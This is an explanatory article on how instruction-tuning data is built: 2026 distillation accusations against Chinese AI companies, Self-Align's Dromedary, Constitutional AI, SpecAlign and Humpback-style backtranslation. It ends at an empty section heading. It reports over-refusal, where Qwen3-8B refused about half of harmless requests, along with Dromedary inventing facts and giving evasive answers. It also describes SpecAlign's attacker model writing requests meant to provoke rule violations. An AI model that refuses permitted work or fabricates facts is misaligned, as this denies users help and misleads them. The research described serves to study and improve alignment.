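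Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with support from other firms. Its post describes the kinds of evidence but does not include the records. The Decoder reported in *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* that the two companies made related complaints the same month. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to the US Congress.

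In September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and named models or model families from five of the six that they said had benefited.

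| Company | Models said to have benefited | Alleged teachers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, V3 | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | GPT-4o for K2, Claude Fable 5 for K3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | M2 | Claude and Gemini models |
| StepFun | Step 4 | Claude and GPT-5 models |

They also accused Z.AI, the sixth company, of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

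The advisory's claim about DeepSeek cannot be correct as written. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek used the listed teachers between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 had appeared in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or given the wrong period. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, although that model is open-weight.

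On 30 September OpenAI published its own report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which used "adversarial distillation" to mean the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to improve another. "Adversarial" here means hostile and does not refer to training with a generator and a discriminator. OpenAI said the campaign had begun in early July and sought the private reasoning that its models write before they answer. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

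OpenAI linked a central part of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link and declined to give more information "for security reasons".

Both companies then reported on their defences. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said in October that early evidence showed a fall of about 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers obtained. This was measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted, as quoted in Reuters's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and a student model can still learn from ordinary answers. 许 reports that Anthropic also closed tens of thousands of accounts and said it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' paid traffic.

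In November OpenAI followed with *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 新智元, OpenAI said it was closing thousands of connected accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. It also called on Congress to legislate.

### Replies and objections

Johnson asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's accusation and published the article without a response. DeepSeek had answered an earlier form of the charge in 2025, during the peer review of its R1 paper for *Nature*. Its researchers said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, which could include text from those models. Their reply predates the 2026 accusations and contradicts the American agencies' account of how DeepSeek trained R1.

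Anthropic's main argument for restricting distillation is that a company can copy a model's abilities without building comparable protection against their use in cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gudibande and colleagues had found that imitators became less toxic, but their broad dataset included ChatGPT's refusals, and a dataset of programming tasks would contain few. Whether the student learns caution probably depends on which outputs the developer collects. Less toxic language is also a much weaker safeguard than refusing to help with a weapon.

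Anthropic also argues that distillation helps Chinese companies keep pace despite American controls on chip exports, and that observers then wrongly conclude that the controls have failed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions on AI models.

The published counts of exchanges are not enough to support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February are about three times the size of Alpaca's dataset and far fewer than the million or so examples in Tülu 3. The 13 million attributed to MiniMax are about 250 times the size of Alpaca's dataset. An exchange may be a one-line answer or a long programming session, so neither figure measures how much a student model learned.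 There is also evidence that Chinese companies do much of the work themselves. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the American company Cognition's announcement of a programming model, says that Kimi K3 had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning for programming.

Another objection is that the companies are inconsistent. The Decoder introduced Google's and OpenAI's complaints about "data theft" with the words "yes, you read that right", presumably referring to the companies' own use of other people's writing as training data. Their claim that training on someone else's text without permission is theft is weaker if they have done the same, although this does not excuse a breach of contract.

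### When an open teacher has a closed teacher

If the accusations are correct, several widely used open-weight models have already learned from proprietary ones. For example, a student model trained on Kimi K3's responses may pick up reasoning patterns that Kimi K3 learned from Claude Fable 5.

SWE-2 shows how dependence on proprietary models could spread from one model to another. Cognition built it by further training Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 scored 44.2 per cent on FrontierCode, Cognition's own programming test, and Cognition's reinforcement learning raised the score to 50.0, so most of SWE-2's performance came from K3. If the NSA, CISA and FBI are right about K3, some of K3's ability came from Claude, but no published measurement shows how much.

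Research on instruction data often uses Qwen models as teachers. The agencies' specific claims about Alibaba concern late 2025, after it had released Qwen2.5 in 2024 and the first Qwen3 models in April 2025, so these claims do not cover the teachers in *DS²-INSTRUCT* and *CoT-Self-Instruct*. The advisory's general statement about the Qwen family is too vague to show whether earlier versions learned from proprietary models.

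An open teacher still gives a developer practical independence, because its owner cannot withdraw or change the downloaded copy and other researchers can repeat the experiment with the same weights. A proprietary service does not guarantee this. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation could unknowingly train on degraded text.

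Independence from proprietary writing is harder to establish, and choosing a base model does not guarantee it. By early 2023 people had posted so much ChatGPT output online that Gudibande and colleagues could collect tens of thousands of examples for free. Any company that gathers web pages for pretraining may collect the same text. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020, could not have learned from ChatGPT output. To establish that a more recent base model did not, a developer would have to know what was in its pretraining data.

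## How Dromedary answers from written principles

Alpaca and Vicuna learned how an assistant should behave from the answers of OpenAI's models. Sun, Shen and colleagues instead wrote the desired behaviour down as a list of principles in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). Their method, Self-Align, turned Meta's base model LLaMA-65B into an assistant called Dromedary. By their count, the method used fewer than 300 lines of human-written text: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples. LLaMA-65B and fine-tuned copies of it generated almost all of the training answers.

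### The four stages

LLaMA first generated 267,597 prompts with the Self-Instruct procedure, starting from the usual 175 seeds. To get harder prompts as well, Sun and colleagues listed 20 types of question that a model with no access to new information cannot answer or may get wrong. These include questions that need real-time information, legal expertise or knowledge of future events. They wrote one seed question for each type, and LLaMA generated new topics and then new questions, which added 99,121 prompts. Not all the types are as hard as this description suggests, since the seed for scientific knowledge is a question about the chemical formula of water. The seed for real-time information, a question about the current weather in New York, comes up again at later stages.

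In the second stage, LLaMA answers the requests with the 16 principles and the five example conversations in its prompt. Each principle is a sentence or two with a short name. Under principle 7 (candor), the assistant admits when it does not know something. Under principle 8 (knowledge recitation), it recites relevant passages from sources such as Wikipedia, and principle 9 (static) rules out real-time information. In the examples, the assistant writes a short passage of "internal thoughts" before each answer. When asked "what is the weather?", it notes there that the answer needs current information and selects principles 3 (helpful), 7 and 9. It then explains that it has no weather data and suggests a forecast website or the local news. LLaMA continues this pattern for every new request. After filtering out poor answers, the team had 258,878 request-answer pairs, about 71 per cent of the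 original number of requests.

The third stage, "principle engraving", trains LLaMA-65B on these pairs without the principles, the examples or the thoughts. For a weather question, only the question and the answer about having no weather data would remain. The prompt keeps a short introduction that describes Dromedary as helpful, ethical and reliable and gives its training cut-off as September 2021. The team also added 910 modified pairs from the Vicuna project to teach the model its own identity. The count of 300 lines does not include these pairs.

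The engraved model's answers were often too short. In the fourth stage, "verbose cloning", Sun and colleagues gave it a prompt describing an "extensive" Dromedary that writes long, detailed answers. They had it answer the requests again, then trained the original LLaMA-65B on 358,777 of these longer answers, leaving that description out of the training prompts. When they asked the final model about the weather in New York today, it gave the city's population and land area.

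### Why the model no longer needs the principles

Dromedary is LLaMA fine-tuned on answers that LLaMA itself generated with the written principles in its prompt. The training examples leave out the principles and pair each answer with the request alone. LLaMA is less likely to give these answers without the principles, and supervised fine-tuning raises their probability, so the model learns to produce them from the request alone. Keeping the principles in the training prompt would have changed the model little, because LLaMA already gave the answers roughly the right probability with that prompt.

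Suppose LLaMA answers that it has no weather data 80 per cent of the time with the principles in its prompt and 5 per cent of the time without them. About 80 per cent of the training answers will then contain that statement. The loss is lowest when the student also makes the statement 80 per cent of the time, without the principles in its prompt.

Researchers call this context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which introduced the term, gives the loss as

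$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ the prompt, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $X$ the text. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. If the only choice is whether to make the admission, it starts at $0.8\ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.95)$, or about 1.91, and falls to zero as the student reaches 80 per cent. Self-Align trains on sampled answers instead of full probabilities, but the target is much the same.

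Fine-tuning LLaMA on the text of the 16 principles would mainly teach it to write lists of principles. The 2021 paper illustrates how fine-tuning on a text differs from putting it in the prompt, using the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on the list does not start by predicting 64.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines context distillation as a setup where the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the prompt. It names safety and alignment instructions as prime candidates for this, because they otherwise take up space in every conversation. According to *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), a model can absorb abstract statements, concrete examples and step-by-step reasoning this way. These correspond to the three things Self-Align deletes.

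Sun and colleagues found that the engraved model did better on alignment tests than LLaMA with the full prompt. Earlier evidence had slightly favoured prompting, with contractors in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* preferring the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 per cent of the time. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) supports Sun and colleagues' finding. On medical questions, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4 per cent on its own, 72.2 with a prompt optimised for medicine and 75.2 after distillation of that prompt. The score rose to 76.7 with the paper's on-policy version, in which the student writes the answers and the prompted teacher supplies the target probabilities for each token. Some of the gain over the prompt may come from training on questions from the same dataset.

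### True answers and empty ones

Sun and colleagues tested Dromedary on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. It scored 69 on the multiple-choice version, a record at the time and ahead of GPT-4. However, the models were not all tested the same way. Sun and colleagues had Dromedary rate each option as true or false and ranked the options by the result, but took the other models' scores from OpenAI.

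In the written version, which gives a clearer picture, specially trained models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The table also includes HHH Eval, which tests whether a model can pick the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | True | True and informative | HHH overall | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
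| LLaMA-65B | 57 | 53 | 77 | 71 | 72 |
| Alpaca, rebuilt at 65B | 47 | 47 | 79 | 76 | 72 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 59 | – | – | – |
| Vicuna 13B | 84 | 84 | – | – | – |
| ChatGPT | – | – | 87 | 95 | 80 |
| Dromedary before stage four | 74 | 57 | 85 | 91 | 74 |
| Dromedary, final | 72 | 61 | 83 | 91 | 74 |

Before stage four, Dromedary gave true answers 17 points more often than LLaMA, but answers that were both true and informative only 4 points more often, so most of the improvement came from answers that were true but told the user very little. Longer answers helped somewhat but lowered the overall HHH score by 2 points, a drop that Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax".

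GPT-4 compared the models' answers to Vicuna's 80 questions and rated the final Dromedary above text-davinci-003 and Alpaca but below ChatGPT and Vicuna. Dromedary's prompt for this test included two example conversations, one of which contained a question and answer from the Vicuna project. Vicuna has a fifth of Dromedary's parameters, so training on answers from a strong proprietary teacher more than made up for its smaller size. Relative to the other models, Dromedary did best on questions that needed reasoning, such as mathematics and programming, and worst on knowledge, role-play and writing.

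The five example conversations probably encouraged evasive answers, since in three of them the assistant explains that it cannot answer. The principles and examples also filled about 1,800 tokens of LLaMA's limited context, so the team capped each answer at 256 tokens. The team later built Dromedary-2 using better examples and Llama 2's longer context, and it performed better even without stage four.

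Sun and colleagues acknowledge two other persistent faults in Dromedary. One is that it answers indirectly, as it did when asked about the weather. LLaMA, Alpaca and text-davinci-003 all invented a forecast, while Vicuna answered that it had no live data. Dromedary gave a list of facts that began with "Here is what I know about", a phrase from the example in which the assistant recites Wikipedia on alpacas. It seems to have learned principle 8 too well and applied it where it should have applied principle 9.

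The model's other fault is that it invents facts. One seed prompt and one example conversation include a question about Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, and in the example the assistant correctly replies that it has no information. The final Dromedary described Sun as a professor in Santa Cruz, born in 1966. The finished model therefore failed on two of the five example questions when they were asked in nearly the same words. The team did not measure the effect of individual principles or have people evaluate the answers, and listed both as future work.

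### Criticism after the answer

Anthropic had already produced training data from written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained on human preference labels to be helpful, but not trained to avoid harm. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then prompted it to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it pointed to the invasion of privacy and the possible illegality. When they prompted it to rewrite the answer, it advised against hacking. The training pair consists of the original request and the rewritten answer, without the criticism.

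Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round of criticism. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a base model had written the rest. To keep the assistant useful, they added the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests written by people, then trained a base model on the whole set.

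Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than the helpful model, but more harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It became less harmful than both after a second phase of reinforcement learning, in which a model's preferences replaced human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness. After this phase it was almost never evasive, because it explained its objections, whereas earlier assistants had simply refused. But too much of this training produced stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

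Self-Align applies its principles before the model answers, so it can start from a base model, but the whole list has to fit into one prompt. Constitutional AI applies its principles one at a time after the model answers, so the list can be much longer, but the method needs a model that can already criticise and rewrite on request. Anthropic had built such a model with its own human labels. A developer without such labels would have to start with somebody else's tuned model.

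### Data from a full specification

Developers have since moved from short lists to long documents, called model specifications, that set out how a model should behave in many situations. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) generates preference pairs from such a document, using rules from OpenAI's published specification. It tags each rule by features such as its subject and whether it requires or forbids something. It then draws 8 to 13 rules at a time and ranks them to establish which takes priority in a conflict.

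Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o plans how to provoke a violation of the rules and writes a request. GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, answers without seeing the rules, and GPT-5.2 checks the answer against them. If it finds no violation, GPT-4o tries again, for up to five rounds. An answer that breaks a rule becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The model in training then writes the chosen half with the rules in its prompt. The training example contains the request and both answers but not the rules, so the model again learns to answer as it would with the prompt. After each successful attack, the attacking and answering models can swap roles to keep the attacks varied.

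Wang and colleagues built ten specifications, with between 277 and 720 pairs for each, and trained three tuned open-weight models with a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. GPT-4o mini scored from 0 to 1 how well the answers followed each rule. The table shows the average results over the ten specifications.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
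| gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 | 0.92 |

All three models improved on every specification. The improvement did not come from refusing more, since Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 51 per cent to between 31 and 36 per cent. But those percentages are consistent with a test of only 59 prompts, in which one answer changes the score by 1.7 points.

A pair costs about four cents, two thirds of which goes to judging by GPT-5.2. Its verdicts can be debatable. In one example, a donor will rescue a struggling clinic only if a private client gets priority. The answer weighed medical need, transparency and public trust, and GPT-5.2 judged it generally ethical and safe. GPT-5.2 still recorded a violation because the answer did not show enough "big-picture thinking", and the answer became an example of what to avoid.

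SpecAlign uses no proprietary teacher for the chosen answers, but closed models write requests, identify answers that break the rules and score the result. The training also includes about 4,000 examples from Alpaca's dataset, all written by text-davinci-003.

### Whether a model must already understand the principles

The main objection to all these methods is that a model cannot follow a principle it cannot already interpret correctly. Context distillation makes this objection stronger, because the teacher is the same model with a longer prompt. If LLaMA misinterprets a principle, its answers contain the error, and training on them makes the error permanent.

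Larger models gain more from written guidance. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* tested a prompt of 14 example conversations on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The prompt confused the smaller models on programming tasks but helped the two largest. Its effect on toxic replies to toxic prompts also grew with model size. Ye and colleagues found that smaller models got worse when their prompts included lessons written by a larger model, but benefited when the larger model read the lessons and acted as their teacher. This suggests that the model reading the guidance has to be able to use it, while the student can be weaker.

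A model can understand a principle without being able to explain it well. Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter model often made inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, yet its rewritten answers were generally less harmful. Skipping the criticism made little difference for large models. The 14 conversations in the 2021 prompt never showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, but models with that prompt still got better at recognising harmless answers. They must have learned something about harm in pretraining, and the prompt brought it out.

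Dromedary's results suggest that written principles do less for honesty than for harmlessness. On HHH Eval, it scored 20 points above LLaMA for harmlessness but only 2 points above for honesty. Recognising a request for help with a crime takes general knowledge that LLaMA already had. Answering honestly about a particular person requires the model to detect whether it has information about that person, and a written rule cannot supply that ability. In the example about Zhiqing Sun, a human wrote the thought that identified the gap in the assistant's knowledge, but the model had to reach that conclusion on its own and failed to do so.

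The model can select the right principle and still fail to follow it. When a user asked for a paragraph about "your family situation", the model selected principle 10, which calls for a clarifying question. It then replied that it had no family and could not answer, without asking whether the user wanted a sample paragraph. Sun and colleagues chose this exchange as a good example of their method.

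## How Humpback finds instructions for existing human text

LLaMA wrote every answer in Dromedary's main training set, and some of those answers contained invented facts. The web has millions of texts by people who knew their subject, but few come with a request that they answer. Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, used such texts as the responses and had a model write the missing requests. They called the resulting assistant Humpback.

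The idea comes from machine translation. To train a German-to-English translator, researchers can take English sentences that people wrote, have a model translate them into German, and train on the pairs. The model's mistakes are only in the German input, so the translator still learns to produce human English. Humpback similarly trains on model-written instructions paired with human text as the output. Li and colleagues used prompt masking, which excludes the instruction from the training loss, so a clumsy instruction does limited harm as long as the text answers it.

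### Predicting the request from the answer

Li and colleagues began with 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They took only the first exchange of a conversation, and only English answers with the top rank. They then fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs in both directions. One copy learned to answer requests in the usual way. The other, the backward model, received the answer and learned to produce the request, with the loss

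$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backward}} = -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log P(x \mid y)$$

where $x$ is a request and $y$ its answer. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss with the two halves swapped.

The documents came from ClueWeb, a corpus of popular web pages. A program cut the pages at their headings, dropped near-duplicates and headings that suggested menus or advertising, and kept segments of 600 to 3,000 characters. The backward model wrote a request for each of 502,133 segments.

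One segment about diamonds begins by naming the round old European cut as the favourite for engagement rings in the Art Deco era. Three short sections follow, on the Asscher cut (invented by a Dutch diamond cutter in 1902), the baguette cut (brought back by Cartier in 1912), and the emerald cut. The backward model wrote this instruction for the segment: "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." The instruction and the unchanged text form the training pair. Fine-tuning on this pair makes LLaMA more likely to produce the details about Asscher and Cartier, whether or not it had already learned them.

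The match is good but not perfect. The request calls for a list, but most of the text describes the shape and history of three cuts. The text also dates the standard emerald cut to the 1940s, after the Art Deco period. In another example, the text advertises one-to-one sports coaching for people with disabilities. The backward model wrote a request from the business owner, asking what to put in a leaflet for parents. The advertisement is an odd reply because it addresses the parents rather than the owner.

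### How the model grades its own pairs

To remove such pairs, Li and colleagues used the copy of LLaMA that answers requests to grade each pair from 1 to 5. Under the grading prompt, text that is off-topic, promotional or taken from a forum gets a 1. A helpful, complete text that reads like a blog post gets a 3, and a 5 requires "a perfect answer from an AI Assistant". The scale therefore measures both how good a human text is and how closely it resembles an assistant's answer.

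The team trained LLaMA on the seeds and the best-graded pairs, then used this improved model to grade all the pairs again and select the training data for the final model. After the second round, 195,043 pairs scored at least 4, and 41,821, about one in twelve of all the pairs graded, met the strictest cutoff of 4.5.

The graders judged the pairs poorly. A team member labelled 250 pairs by hand and found a fifth of them good. The table compares each grader's choices with those labels and gives the win rate of LLaMA 7B after training on 100 examples the grader chose.

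| Grader | Share of its choices that were good | Share of the good pairs it found | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, first round | 44% | 9% | 35.7% |
| LLaMA, second round | 52% | 44% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0% |

Choosing pairs at random would give 20 per cent in the first column, so even the first grader more than doubled the share of good pairs among those selected. It missed nearly all the good pairs, but this matters less when half a million candidates are available. The win rates have margins of error of about three points, too wide to rank the graders with confidence. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 here only for comparison, not to build the dataset.

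Humpback also marks the two kinds of training data. It adds "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." to each seed request and "Answer with knowledge from web search." to each web request. When the finished model is used, the prompt includes both sentences, a combination that never occurred in training. In one test, this gave a win rate of 66.5 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent for a model trained and used without the sentences.

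### More data and better data

In the central experiment, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on increasing amounts of data from three sets: all the pairs, those that scored at least 4, and those that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003. Adding data improved the answers with either selected set but not with the full set, and the stricter selection worked better. This is evidence against a conclusion drawn from LIMA, a LLaMA model tuned on 1,000 hand-picked examples, that a few thousand good examples are enough.

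The selected web pairs could not replace the human seeds. Adding more web pairs without the seeds helped no more than the same increase in seed data, and the large gains came from training on both. The seeds presumably teach the model to respond like an assistant, while the web text adds subjects and kinds of writing that the 3,200 seed conversations do not cover.

Shen and colleagues later reported results that fit this pattern. They compared their method, which uses no seed pairs, with backtranslation without a grading step. On texts from Alpaca-GPT4, backtranslation raised Llama 3.1 8B's average on four tests from 47.1 per cent to between 49.6 and 50.8. On texts from Dolly, the six versions of backtranslation averaged between 45.6 and 48.0, and three of them scored below the untrained model. Using four times as many seed pairs made no consistent difference.

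To compare datasets of different origin, Li and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on between 100 and 51,200 examples from each, with the same number of training steps at each size, and fitted the results to

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

where $w$ is the win rate in per cent, $N$ the number of examples, and $C$ a constant that sets the height of the curve. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how much the model gains each time the dataset grows by a given factor.

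| Dataset | Source of the responses | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | OpenAssistant and selected web text | 6.95 |
| WizardLM | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 5.69 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 4.53 |
| OpenAssistant | People | 4.43 |
| LIMA | People | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | Older language-processing datasets | 0.22 |

Li and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm. If it is natural, doubling the data adds $\alpha \times 0.69$ points, which is 4.8 for Humpback, 3.9 for WizardLM and 1.4 for Alpaca. Another base would change these amounts but not their ratios, so doubling Humpback's data adds about three and a half times as many points as doubling Alpaca's.

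The coefficient $\alpha$ describes only the slope, so a dataset with a lower $\alpha$ and a higher $C$ can still produce the better model at a given size. The comparison also puts Alpaca at a disadvantage, because its teacher, text-davinci-003, was the opponent in the test. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would win only about half the time, a limit that did not apply to students of GPT-4.

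### Results against other assistants

The larger Humpback models took AlpacaEval 1.0, which has 805 requests, again with GPT-4 as judge.

| Model | Instruction data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 human examples | 62.7% |
| Guanaco 65B | 9,000 human examples from OpenAssistant | 71.8% |
| Humpback 65B | 3,200 human examples and 41,821 web pairs | 83.7% |
| Humpback 70B | The same | 87.9% |
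| Vicuna 33B | 140,000 distilled examples | 89.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 1.4 million human annotations | 92.7% |

The first three models share a base model, LLaMA 65B, and none of them learned from another model's answers. Guanaco was trained on the same human conversations as Humpback, with almost three times as many examples, so Humpback's 12-point lead is good evidence that the web pairs helped. Humpback 70B and Llama 2 Chat also share a base, Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta tuned with more than 400 times as many human annotations, scored almost 5 points higher. Vicuna's result is less favorable to the method, since Vicuna has half of Humpback's parameters and scored slightly higher after training on a proprietary teacher's answers.

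Li and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against those of 29 crowd workers chosen from 1,000 applicants. The workers roughly agreed with GPT-4, and they also preferred Humpback 65B to LIMA, Guanaco and text-davinci-003.

The web text helped most with requests for information or advice, where the web has most to offer. Out of 251 test requests, the web pairs turned 41 failures of the seed-only model into successes. Thirty of these asked for information or advice, and only three asked for reasoning. In one of the mathematics examples, Humpback's answer is also wrong, so the example is not a success. A jogger runs a three-mile course twice, in 20 and then 25 minutes, and the question asks for the average speed. The seed-only model counted one lap and answered 4 miles per hour. Humpback correctly counted six miles in 45 minutes but answered 13.33 miles per hour instead of 8. Humpback also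 failed at requests for unusual formats, such as a cat drawn in text characters or a sentence in which every word begins with Y.

LLaMA itself wrote the instructions and selected the pairs, so the only outside model used in making Humpback was the final judge. The documents probably contained no chatbot text either, because ClueWeb22 came out some months before ChatGPT.

### Why web text makes awkward answers

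People write web pages to sell something, tell a story or inform readers, and rarely to answer one person's request. Humpback therefore discards eleven of every twelve pairs of instructions and text. The method depends on a grader that can identify the good pairs and a corpus that contains enough good text.

*REInstruct* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2024) tried to repeat the work at a smaller scale, using LLaMA 7B as both writer and grader, with 32,000 segments from C4, a free web corpus. In the first round, the model gave about half of the segments a 5 and the other half a 4. In the second, it gave almost all of them a 5, so the grading no longer selected anything. Chen and colleagues therefore treated this as equivalent to training on the raw texts, which gave a win rate of 49.2 per cent, compared with 61.7 per cent for training on the 3,000 human seeds alone. They suggest that Humpback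 may have used a larger model to grade, and that ClueWeb's pages are better than C4's.

They had already filtered these segments with simple rules that favour instructional texts and exclude those that often use "I" or "we". One text that passed explains how to remove scratches from windowpanes, then ends by recommending a repair company. Using it as the answer to "How do I remove scratches from windowpanes?" would teach an assistant to advertise.

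### Rewriting the documents

One remedy is to have a model rewrite the document as a proper answer. Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rewrite 4,000 texts, then trained LLaMA 7B on the results so that it could rewrite the rest. The windowpane text became a list of five steps that left out the repair company. Training on the seeds and 8,000 rewritten pairs raised the win rate to 63.8 per cent, and using 32,000 pairs raised it to 65.4. When the model tuned only on the human seeds did the rewriting, the win rate was 56.6 per cent, lower than with no web text. Chen and colleagues class their method as non-distilled, but they relied on ChatGPT for the rewriting that made the web text useful.

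An open-weight model can do the same job. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2 70B Chat to rewrite documents from Dolma, an open corpus, and trained the Llama 2 70B base model on 51,200 pairs. Selection alone gave a win rate of 87.4 per cent on AlpacaEval, rewriting alone 90.5, and both together 91.7. A 7B chat model and a model tuned only on the seeds both produced worse rewrites. The best trained model scored one point below the 92.7 per cent that Li and colleagues list for Llama 2 70B Chat, whose ability to rewrite depends on Meta's 1.4 million human annotations.

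A rewriter could ignore the document and answer from memory, which would make the method plain distillation. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 2 70B Chat the same 25,600 requests with and without the documents. A model trained on the rewritten answers scored 90.2 per cent, and one trained on the unaided answers scored 87.6 per cent. The documents helped, though less than the choice of rewriter might suggest.

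Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, gave the rewriter still more to do. For two thirds of their pairs, the document becomes part of the request. A model reads the document, writes an instruction for reworking it, and then carries out that instruction. With the diamond page, the request might be the page followed by an instruction to put the cuts and their dates in a table, and the response would be the table. For the remaining third, the model guesses a request that the document would answer, as Humpback's backward model does. The model first answers that request from memory, then revises its answer with the document in view.

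This method needs no seed pairs because a tuned model replaces both the backward model and the grader. Jiang and colleagues made one dataset of 100,000 pairs with the open-weight Llama 3 70B Instruct and another with OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4o mini, which cost $38.57 in fees. They also used Llama 3 70B Instruct to apply backtranslation to the same web documents. The scores are Llama 3 8B's averages on four instruction-following tests.

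| Training data | Writer of the responses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.3 |
| Backtranslation | Web authors | 13.7 |
| Magpie, which uses no documents | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 24.2 |
| Web Reconstruction | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 28.2 |
| Web Reconstruction | GPT-4o mini | 33.7 |

The rewritten data did twice as well as the raw web text. But Magpie, which used the same Llama model and no documents, achieved more than two thirds of that improvement, so most of it probably came from having a tuned model write the responses. Another experiment supports this. When GPT-4o mini's first answers went into the dataset without revision, the average score on three instruction-following tests fell only from 28.4 to 27.9.

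### Documents as settings for requests

A web page can also be used to generate only the request. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* that people ask for things in a particular situation and for a reason, and that requests guessed from a text tend to lack both. To build their dataset, SynthQuestions, they had a model read a document, invent a user with a motive, and write what that user would ask. From a medical abstract about testing thyroid samples for several mutations at once, the model invented a researcher who is developing a cancer test and knows the limits of the current one. It then had the researcher ask how to design a test that overcomes those limits, and the abstract could not serve as the answer to that question.

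Llama 3 8B Instruct invents the users and their motives. Its prompt contains examples that the 70B version prepared from real requests, and Zhu and colleagues name that larger model as their data generator. This teacher is open-weight, but it now writes the answers too, and only the subject of the human document remains. The real requests also depend partly on closed models. Zhu and colleagues selected 29,000 of them from seven collections that they describe as human-labelled, but their own statistics list one of these, UltraChat, as synthetic. Li and colleagues count UltraChat among the datasets distilled from ChatGPT or GPT-4.

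The invented situations improve the requests. Llama 3 8B trained on 100,000 of these examples had a win rate of 15.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0. It reached at most 10.9 per cent when trained on requests that Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote from the real examples alone, without a document, user or motive. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 58 to 45 per cent. Training on the full million examples gave a win rate of 19.2 per cent, compared with 10.1 for Humpback 70B, though part of that difference comes from the newer base model.

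### When the model's version scores higher

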